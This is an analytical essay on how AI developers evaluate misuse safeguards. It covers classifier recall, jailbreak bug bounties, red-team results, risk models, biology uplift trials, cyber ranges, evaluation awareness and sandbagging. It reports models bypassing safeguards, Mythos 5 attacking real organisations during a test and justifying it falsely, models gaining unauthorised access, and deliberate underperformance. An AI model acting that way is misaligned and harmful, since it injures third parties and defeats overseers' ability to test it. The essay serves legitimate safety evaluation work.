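The 95% recall comes from multiplying 98% by 97%. The two rates can be multiplied because the 97% was measured only on harmful exchanges that the probe had already escalated. A developer that tested the two parts separately would also need to know whether they miss the same cases.

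A system that blocks an exchange only when both the probe and the classifier flag it has higher recall when their misses overlap. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the probe misses 20 and the classifier would miss 30 on its own. If these are 50 different exchanges, the system's recall is 95%. If the probe's 20 misses are all among the classifier's 30, recall is 97%.

Combining the probe's score with the classifier's helps when the two miss different cases, because a high score from one can make up for a low score from the other. It helps little when the same disguise gets past both. An exchange that the probe never escalates doesn't get a combined score, so it makes sense to set the probe's threshold low.

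Attackers can also reuse a method that works. If all ten harmful exchanges come from one person who has found a universal jailbreak, the system may miss every one, so an average recall of 95% is a poor measure of what a determined attacker can achieve.

A higher false-positive rate is easier to accept when a flag doesn't interrupt anyone. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation just after responding. This adds little computation, because the conversation is already in memory and the assessment takes only a few tokens. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

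At a 1% false-alarm rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms. That would be a serious problem if each one blocked an answer, but self-assessment happens too late to block the response it assesses. Anthropic uses it to find misuse that other methods miss and to improve its other classifiers.

### What happens when a classifier triggers

If a classifier flags a request before the model starts to answer, the system can refuse it. If the answer becomes harmful only partway through, the system can stop it there but can't take back what the user has already read. A classifier that checks answers as they appear therefore has to act early, often before the harmful part is complete.

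The third option is fallback. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged Fable 5 request goes automatically to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose automatic fallback. Fable 5 also kept the older classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which block requests without rerouting them.

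Rerouting an attacker's requests to a weaker model limits the attacker to roughly what that model can do. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 of the 16 steps towards full control of the program, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. An attacker whose requests all go to Opus 4.8 gains no advantage from using Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 provided no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

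That conclusion is strongest for requests the classifiers catch immediately. In the ExploitBench runs, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5, the stronger model, had already done some of the work. Opus could in principle continue from a good plan or a half-finished exploit. Anthropic based its conclusion on how consistently the classifiers triggered and did not report separate cyber scores for Fable 5. Testing complete tasks that start on Fable 5 and end on Opus would show more directly whether the early help mattered.

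The limit also depends on which model receives the rerouted request. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to fall back to the most recent Opus model, so the limit would have risen with each new Opus release. But in September, Fable 5.1 still sent flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, even though Opus 5 was available and much better at writing exploits.

For legitimate users, an answer from a weaker model is usually better than no answer, so rerouting requests makes a wide safety margin easier to tolerate. Anthropic still loosened its biology blocks in August.

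Long tasks are especially vulnerable to false positives because the classifier can trigger at every step. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on the coding test Terminal-Bench fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Anthropic expected its safeguards to intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 still scored only slightly below Mythos 5, so falling back does not necessarily ruin a task.

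### The hidden limits on AI development

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, it had one restriction that Anthropic did not intend users to notice. Anthropic wanted to limit the model's help with developing rival frontier models, including work on pretraining pipelines (the systems that carry out a model's main training), large-scale training infrastructure and AI chips. Anthropic would alter the prompt or steer the model's internal activations so that Fable 5 answered these requests less effectively, rather than refusing or falling back.

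Anthropic disclosed this in the system card but said that, unlike the cyber and biology ones, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers that lacked comparable safeguards, although it was uncertain how serious this risk was. It had found that Mythos 5 was well below its threshold for automated research, so the restriction did not follow from a capability threshold. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

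That is a reason to restrict the work, but it doesn't explain why the restriction should be secret. The best case for secrecy is probably that a visible refusal helps people get around a classifier, because they can reword a request until it is no longer refused. Someone who receives a plausible but weaker answer may never realise that there is a restriction.

Critics objected that a tool should do what the user asks or say that it won't. A researcher who unknowingly receives a deliberately poor answer could spend days looking for a mistake in their own code, or draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. Users could not report false positives, because they would not know about them. Although few requests would trigger the limits, users might suspect them whenever they got a disappointing answer about AI development.

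Anthropic changed course within two days, admitting it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. By 11 June, Anthropic had rewritten the relevant parts of the system card.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Making the fallback visible addresses the complaint about deception, but Anthropic still uses a safeguard to hold back its competitors, which serves its commercial interests as well as its stated safety concern. Anthropic says the classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Because the fallback is now visible, users can notice when the classifiers affect more than they should.

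Hiding the restriction on help with AI development seems harder to justify than the restriction itself. Anthropic had been willing to show users when it blocked help with cyberattacks and biology, where attackers can also learn from refusals and the potential harm is more direct.

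## Testing whether the safeguards are strong enough to release

Before releasing a restricted model, developers run a second round of tests with the safeguards switched on. The earlier tests measure how much the model can help someone when no safeguards are in place. The second round measures how much time and skill a person needs to get the same help from the product customers will use.

Anthropic did not expect Fable 5's classifiers to be perfectly robust when it launched the model. A developer in that position has to argue that the remaining bypasses take a lot of time and effort to find, and that it will probably catch anyone who uses one before they do serious harm.

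### The argument for release

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes this argument for the weapons protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy at the time required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic thought nobody could put a credible number on the risk of a catastrophic attack, so it interpreted the requirement qualitatively. Under this reading, it had to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone get a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings that would have required blocking every path or stopping every attempt.

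The argument is a chain of claims:

1. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs dozens of answers over weeks or months.
2. To get them, the novice needs a universal jailbreak that leaves most of the model's ability intact.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find.
4. If someone finds one, Anthropic will probably hear of it through its bug bounty, its monitoring, or the firms it pays to watch forums and black markets.
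5. Anthropic can then fix the weakness, often within one to ten days.
6. Other routes, such as stealing the model or a trusted customer's access key, are unlikely to work.

From these claims, Anthropic estimated that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Assuming each fix takes five days, the estimate holds only if a new jailbreak becomes public at most once every 25 to 50 days.

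The first claim matters most. Over an eight-week project, access on one day in ten gives a user five or six days with the model. That could be enough for someone who can ask everything at once, though it would be of little use to someone who needs advice every time an experiment fails. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help from the model, but it thought this less likely and left such threats out of its main analysis.

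The evidence for the third claim came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of them needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their answers contained less detail than an unprotected model's, with an average score of about 4.8 points compared with 7.0, although the four had little reason to improve an answer once it passed. The classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, so they may have been easier to get past.

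For the fifth claim, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the older attacks, and the success rate of the newer ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, though deployment could take days. But the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

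### Turning hours into risk

A developer cannot tell whether a model is safe to release just from knowing that a bypass takes 50 hours. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, describes this problem and a way to solve it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out that solution in full for a hypothetical developer.

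Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A paid red team tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each person gets and how long it takes. Banning the testers' accounts would slow the experiment, so the developer instead adds the time a real attacker would lose to each ban to the recorded time. A separate team measures that lost time by trying to get around the identity checks.

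The developer then estimates how the delay affects an attacker's chance of success. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after t days with the unprotected model, and p_post(t) the same chance with safeguards. If the novice makes Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

With safeguards, the novice takes longer to reach the same chance of success. Suppose 100 requests, at five a day, give a novice a 10% chance. Without safeguards, making those requests takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the total is 80. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 would persist for 80, the safeguards reduce the number who reach that 10% chance by 90%.

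The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. Subtracting the harm expected if nobody had the AI model gives the risk that the model adds.

Most of these inputs are expert guesses, and the result depends heavily on how easily attackers give up. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They define a novice as someone with less than $30,000, so their model does not cover the well-funded teams that led Anthropic to block most biology on Fable 5. The toy model's main advantage is that critics can see which guess they disagree with and change it.

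Their safety case combines this estimate with four other claims: that the developer has found the only way the model could raise the risk above the threshold, that the tests do not overstate the safeguards, that the developer will correct any problem within a month, and that the safeguards will stay in place. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak appearing after release. In the simulation, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects.

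That reasoning works much less well for cybersecurity. Mythos can write some exploits in about half an hour, so an attacker could do damage long before a one-month deadline or even a one-day fix. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. The argument for Fable's cyber safeguards therefore has to rely more on preventing bypasses.

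### When the layers fail together

Suppose that 1,000 people make a serious attempt to misuse a model in a year. If 2% of them find a bypass, and 10% of those finish before the developer detects them, the expected number of successes is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2.

Two successes might be tolerable if each means a stolen customer database, and intolerable if each means a pandemic.

The calculation is right only if the 10% applies to people who have already found a bypass. They are probably more skilled than the average rule-breaker, and so better at avoiding detection. If half of the 20 finish, there are ten successes instead of two. The two layers may also share a weakness, since a disguise that gets past the live classifier could also get past a monitoring system trained on similar examples. Anthropic planned in 2025 to run its monitoring on bug-bounty traffic, which is a good way to measure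 how often the monitoring catches people who have got past the classifiers.

The attempts can also depend on each other. If one person publishes a bypass, people who could never have found it themselves can use it. If 400 of the 1,000 used it and 10% of them finished, there would be 40 successes. A well-known bypass is easier to detect and patch, so 10% may be too high, but even 2% would mean eight successes.

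Years like that could be rare enough that the original estimate looks right in most years. If each year has a 5% chance of 40 successes and otherwise has two, the average is only 3.9 a year. A developer could see results close to its estimate for a decade and still be badly unprepared for the year when a bypass spreads.

### What testers found on Fable 5 and 5.1

Anthropic's published results for Fable 5 (June 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September) concern cyberattacks. For Fable 5, the company wrote realistic offensive tasks, such as creating ransomware, that its older Opus models could usually complete. So if testers could not get Fable to do one, the reason was probably the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Most of the outside testers were security companies.

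| Tester | System tested | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Partial progress |
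| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Similar safeguards, mostly on Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No success |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
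| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 questions | Useful answers to two, both dual-use |

The automated attacker gives the clearest comparison because it tried the same tasks on several models. It could return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. It completed only 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 73% on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both of which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic later revised the tasks, ran the test eight times per model, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

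The bug bounty's 1,000 hours of attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. They made 100,000 attempts, averaging 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick tries. They could not automate their attacks through direct software access to the model, or rewind a conversation after a block. The private competition did use Fable 5, but it was short, and its identity checks limited the number of attempts.

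The UK institute's result is the most worrying. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still working on that when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that it had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of task, so the hours it spent should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

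Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single questions. The institute probably did better because it developed its own jailbreak. Developers can train classifiers on public jailbreaks, so blocking all of them is weak evidence that the model will resist a new one.

Some results also depend on what counts as a bypass. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. In one, the model found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, Anthropic concluded that each request to Fable 5.1 was permitted. Four of those ten sessions still ended with a working exploit, after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. An attacker could use such an exploit regardless of which model wrote each part. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. That may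 be true, but running the same tasks with only the weaker model would have tested it.

A similar dispute arose soon after Fable 5 launched. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, and that Anthropic said the result was not a real jailbreak. A developer that reports "no jailbreaks" therefore also needs to publish its definition of a jailbreak.

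### What a failed search can show

A failed search for bypasses limits how common they are likely to be, but often only loosely. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Gray Swan's attacker got no useful answers to 100 harmful questions, so the true success rate on such questions could still be up to about 3%.

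The same rule applies to hours of testing if testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate. Finding no universal jailbreak in 74 hours is consistent with a rate of one every 25 hours, and finding none in 1,000 hours is consistent with one every 330 hours or so. Sixty attackers working full-time would put in about 10,000 hours a month, enough to find up to 30 universal jailbreaks at the second rate. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that.

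Testers have some advantages over attackers. Anthropic tells them what to aim for, and in the 2025 challenge it graded their answers and let them try again. Clymer and colleagues recommend going further, by giving the red team at least as much information and money as a novice attacker would have, and paying well for success. They also advise against hiring testers who own shares in the developer. Finally, they advise against training the safeguards on the testers' attacks except through the normal process for fixing jailbreaks, because the safeguards might then work only against those testers.

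Attackers, however, have months instead of days, and they can share what they find. They may also have more to gain. In 2025 Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculated as 50 hours' work at $520 an hour. That is good pay for a freelance researcher, but a criminal group or government might offer more, so Anthropic planned to watch for black-market sales.

Testing has to continue after release. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked a recently reported bypass in over 99% of cases.

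### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's main published figure for GPT-6 Astra is a 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks. This figure covers only one layer of the safeguards and does not measure how long an attacker would need to find a new jailbreak. It can't be compared with the 5% figure for Fable 5, which comes from an attacker that adapted to the full set of safeguards and had to finish whole tasks.

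OpenAI's framework allows arguments based on jailbreak resistance, monitoring or trusted access, and each needs different evidence. A refusal rate supports the argument about jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI would notice a successful attacker.

Google's approach matches the two rounds of testing more directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing, using dangerous-capability evaluations as the core evidence. Once a model has the ability, the developer needs a control case, which shows that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. Google's framework doesn't specify how many hours the safeguards must hold up.

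### Who decides that the result is good enough

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. Stating this first matters because a developer that waits for the results can choose a standard its model has already met. Developers should then list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all of this is sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to collect or review some of the evidence and to criticise the final justification.

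Anthropic came close to stating a standard for Fable 5 when it said it expected the classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Whether they did depends on what "hold up" means, because they failed on single questions within hours, but after more than two days the UK institute still could not reliably get a complete attack. Anthropic released the model while the institute was still testing, and said it would move quickly to fix any universal jailbreak that became public.

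Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer consider outside testers' findings when making the final decision, but Anthropic does not describe the testers as having a veto. Under the 2025 safeguards report, the officer had to reconsider the argument before the company released a significantly different model or offered a new form of access. If something weakened the argument after release, such as a rise in public jailbreaks, the officer had 30 days to investigate and act.

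Doubts about the safeguards do not always delay a release. In September, Anthropic found the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and had no evidence of a jailbreak at the top of its severity scale. The company still widened the safety margin temporarily because the model was so capable, so ordinary users faced some extra restrictions because of the remaining uncertainty.

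Anthropic could make these decisions easier to check by stating in advance the tasks, the testers and the number of days for testing, and by letting the testers finish before it releases the model. This might have delayed Fable 5 by days or weeks, and Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from the public for about two months.

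## Where laboratory tests and real use differ

Users work under different conditions from the ones testers choose, so a test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it will be in use. If the model looks more dangerous, the developer blocks legitimate work for little benefit, and if it looks less dangerous, the developer may release it with too little protection. A developer that knows a test is unrealistic therefore also needs to know whether it overstates or understates the danger.

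### Novices in a real laboratory

Nobody can ethically test whether a person with an AI model could make a biological weapon, so developers use substitutes such as written questions. Models already did very well on these tests by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). This result left open whether o3 could help someone who had never worked in a laboratory.

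In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its kind. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

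The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to pick. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

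The AI group did better on parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

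In the chat records, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. This may be why they didn't help more, since a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn from a video what healthy cells look like.

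Novices gained much more when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The exception was a long virology task, on which people scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, and the researchers suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped.

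Written tests therefore seem to have overstated what mid-2025 models could do for novices in a laboratory, but it is less clear how reassuring that is. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants also had just four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A more practised group might have gained more, and the models are now more than a year old.

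Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real project. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and didn't require people to combine the tasks into one project. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

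It also argues that long trials don't fit commercial release schedules, and proposes running them as a separate series, ideally one every six months. Developers could use the results to check how informative their quick tests are, even though the models in each trial would already have successors. Trials with experts would be harder to design, but they matter more for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, because a trial of undergraduates provides almost no evidence about whether a model has reached it.

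Some substitutes can err in either direction, including the DNA-screening test that Anthropic plans to drop, whose grader makes mistakes both ways. A developer can't correct such a score by adding a margin, because it doesn't know whether to move the score up or down. Dropping the test makes sense, but Mythos 5.1's remaining automated results for the known-weapons threshold all point towards danger.

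### A network without defenders

In cybersecurity, testers can have a model carry out a whole attack, but they have to build the target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that setting off alerts carried no penalty.

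AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The models started with a connection to it but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

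Many details of the test affected how dangerous the models looked.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Overstates what users of the public products can do |
| Automated protection, but no person or AI responding to incidents | Overstates the danger |
| Some Windows protections off, including one for passwords | Overstates the danger |
| No security patches from September 2026 or later | Overstates the danger to organisations that update promptly |
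| Router error that let the models pose as machines inside the network | Overstates the danger |
| No real employees or leftover old systems | Probably understates it, since attackers often exploit both |
| No human attacker guiding the model | Understates it |
| No cloud login services, which most organisations use | Unclear |

The router error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers, so AISI can't conclude that they would have got in from outside. The lack of defenders may matter even more, because a competent security team would have time to notice an attacker that experiments on its network for 15 hours.

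The result is still strong evidence of ability. Sol failed every time, so the range was not easy. It also had no prepared route for the Astra models to discover. They formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Attacks are also cheap. If defenders stopped nine attacks out of ten and an attacker could move on to another company after each failure, each success would cost about $1,680 on average at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. A ransomware gang could easily afford that. Cost alone would not deter attackers unless defenders stopped nearly all such attacks or made each one much more expensive.

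Tests on real products avoid some of these problems. In FrontierCyber, a test run by the security company Irregular, models must find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Sol's rates on the first three were 14%, 15% and 17%. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, would have suggested much greater skill. Astra also unexpectedly did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Difficulty for people may be a poor guide to difficulty for a model, so a failure on a "medium" task shouldn't reassure anyone about the harder ones.

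### What changes after release

A developer tests a model with particular tools, for a limited time, and usually on its own. After release, people build better software around it, run it for longer and combine it with other models. These changes mostly mean that the earlier tests underestimate the risk.

The software around a model, often called scaffolding, lets it search the web, run programs and keep track of a long task. The trade association techUK lists scaffolding as a key factor in the rise of AI capabilities in its summary of AISI's December 2025 trends report. In the biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, some of the teams' difficulties came from the software and tools, according to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes. If a later update fixes these problems, the same model will become more useful to the same people. A developer that reassesses risk only when it releases a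 new model would miss this change.

Time limits can hide an ability. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, so if AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, at least half of the model's successes would have counted as failures. Many biology tests last 16 hours or less, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 spent 30 hours formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before its release. Prices also fall. Anthropic charges less for Mythos 5.2 than for its predecessor, so an attacker can now make more attempts on the same budget than in September.

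Spreading work over several sessions helps because the user can check each result before going on. Suppose a project has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. If it has to do all ten in one go, it succeeds about 11% of the time. If the user can spot failures and allow up to three attempts at each step, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time, and the same model completes the whole project about 92% of the time.

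That calculation depends on the user recognising failures, which novices in the Active Site trial struggled to do. In hacking, the user can often see at once whether a step has worked. The same gain in a model's ability could therefore help an amateur hacker much more than an amateur biologist, and automated tests that allow no human correction probably understate what experts in either field can do with a model's help.

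Combining models causes a similar problem, as in the Fable 5.1 sessions that ended with a working exploit. A developer can't detect this problem by testing only its own model, and it can't control what other companies release later.

Some changes favour defenders. Organisations install patches, and security teams use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. An exploit that worked in a September test may fail by December, but only against organisations that keep their systems up to date.

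### Models that recognise a test

Developers also run alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended when it has an opportunity to do something harmful, such as using a password it found by accident. These tests work best if the model treats the situation as real, but recent models often don't. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

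A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and it may have behaved exactly as it would have otherwise, but the test can't establish this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will measure a rate of about 0.3%. In real use, if it never suspected a test, the rate would be 5%, about 17 times higher. Testers could look only at the runs without suspicion, but 1,000 runs would include just 40 of those, with perhaps two cases of misbehaviour, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

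If a model recognises that it is being tested, this undermines a direct test of ability much less than a test of behaviour. Knowing about the test doesn't enable a model to break into a hardened browser, so a success proves that the model has that ability. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have failed on purpose. In a behavioural test, even a success is uncertain, because the model may have behaved well only because it noticed the test.

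Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness, where a model treats a situation as a test, in the model's internal activations as well as in what it writes. An investigator with tools for reading those activations reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test appears to have shaped a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on the model's behaviour.

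This criticism seems fair. A developer that knows in which direction its results are skewed can at least treat them as a best case or a worst case. It could measure the effect of clues that reveal a test by running the same scenario twice, once with the clues and once with as many of them removed as possible, and comparing the results. Making the second version convincing would take a lot of work, and some clues would probably remain.

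It isn't obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in a test than in real use, because it may behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

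Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so knowing that its targets were real might not make it behave better. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

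The advice is sound, because an agent that is careless about whether its targets are real is dangerous whatever it believes. Four other incidents are harder to judge. In these, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the Claude models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The false instructions are a partial excuse that Mythos 5 did not have in AISI's exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

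### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. This would make the model look less dangerous than it is and undermine otherwise reliable tests of ability. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers a related danger called diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does poor work across many tasks. The company thinks the risk of catastrophic harm from this is likely mitigated, but the report's limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

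Testers can check the scores for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. A model that does well on vaccine design but badly on a weapons-related task that needs the same skills may be holding back. On questions with four possible answers, guessing gives a score of about 25%, so a score of 10% over many questions would suggest that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. A model could also perform only slightly below its ability, which would be harder to detect because its scores would look the same as those of a slightly less capable model.

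Testing a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, addresses only the underperformance that refusal training causes, so it doesn't rule out sandbagging for other reasons. A stronger check is to train the model a little further on the task and reward good answers. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had the ability already, because so little training would rarely teach a difficult skill from scratch. This method needs tasks that can be graded reliably, so it is practical for exploits, which either work or don't, but much less so for an original plan in biology.

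Testers can also check the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or its internal activations, for signs that it is holding back. The written reasoning may become less useful. AISI says its pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model's stated reasons can also be misleading, and testers who had taken Mythos 5's invalid justifications at face value would have misunderstood why it attacked.

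### The tested version and the product

Even a realistic test can be misleading if users get a different version of the system. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of test requests through the bare programming interface, which developers use to connect their own software, and to 99.53% on claude.ai. That is about 53 harmful responses per 1,000 requests through the interface, compared with about five on claude.ai. Claude.ai adds Anthropic's own instructions to each conversation, which probably explains much of the difference.

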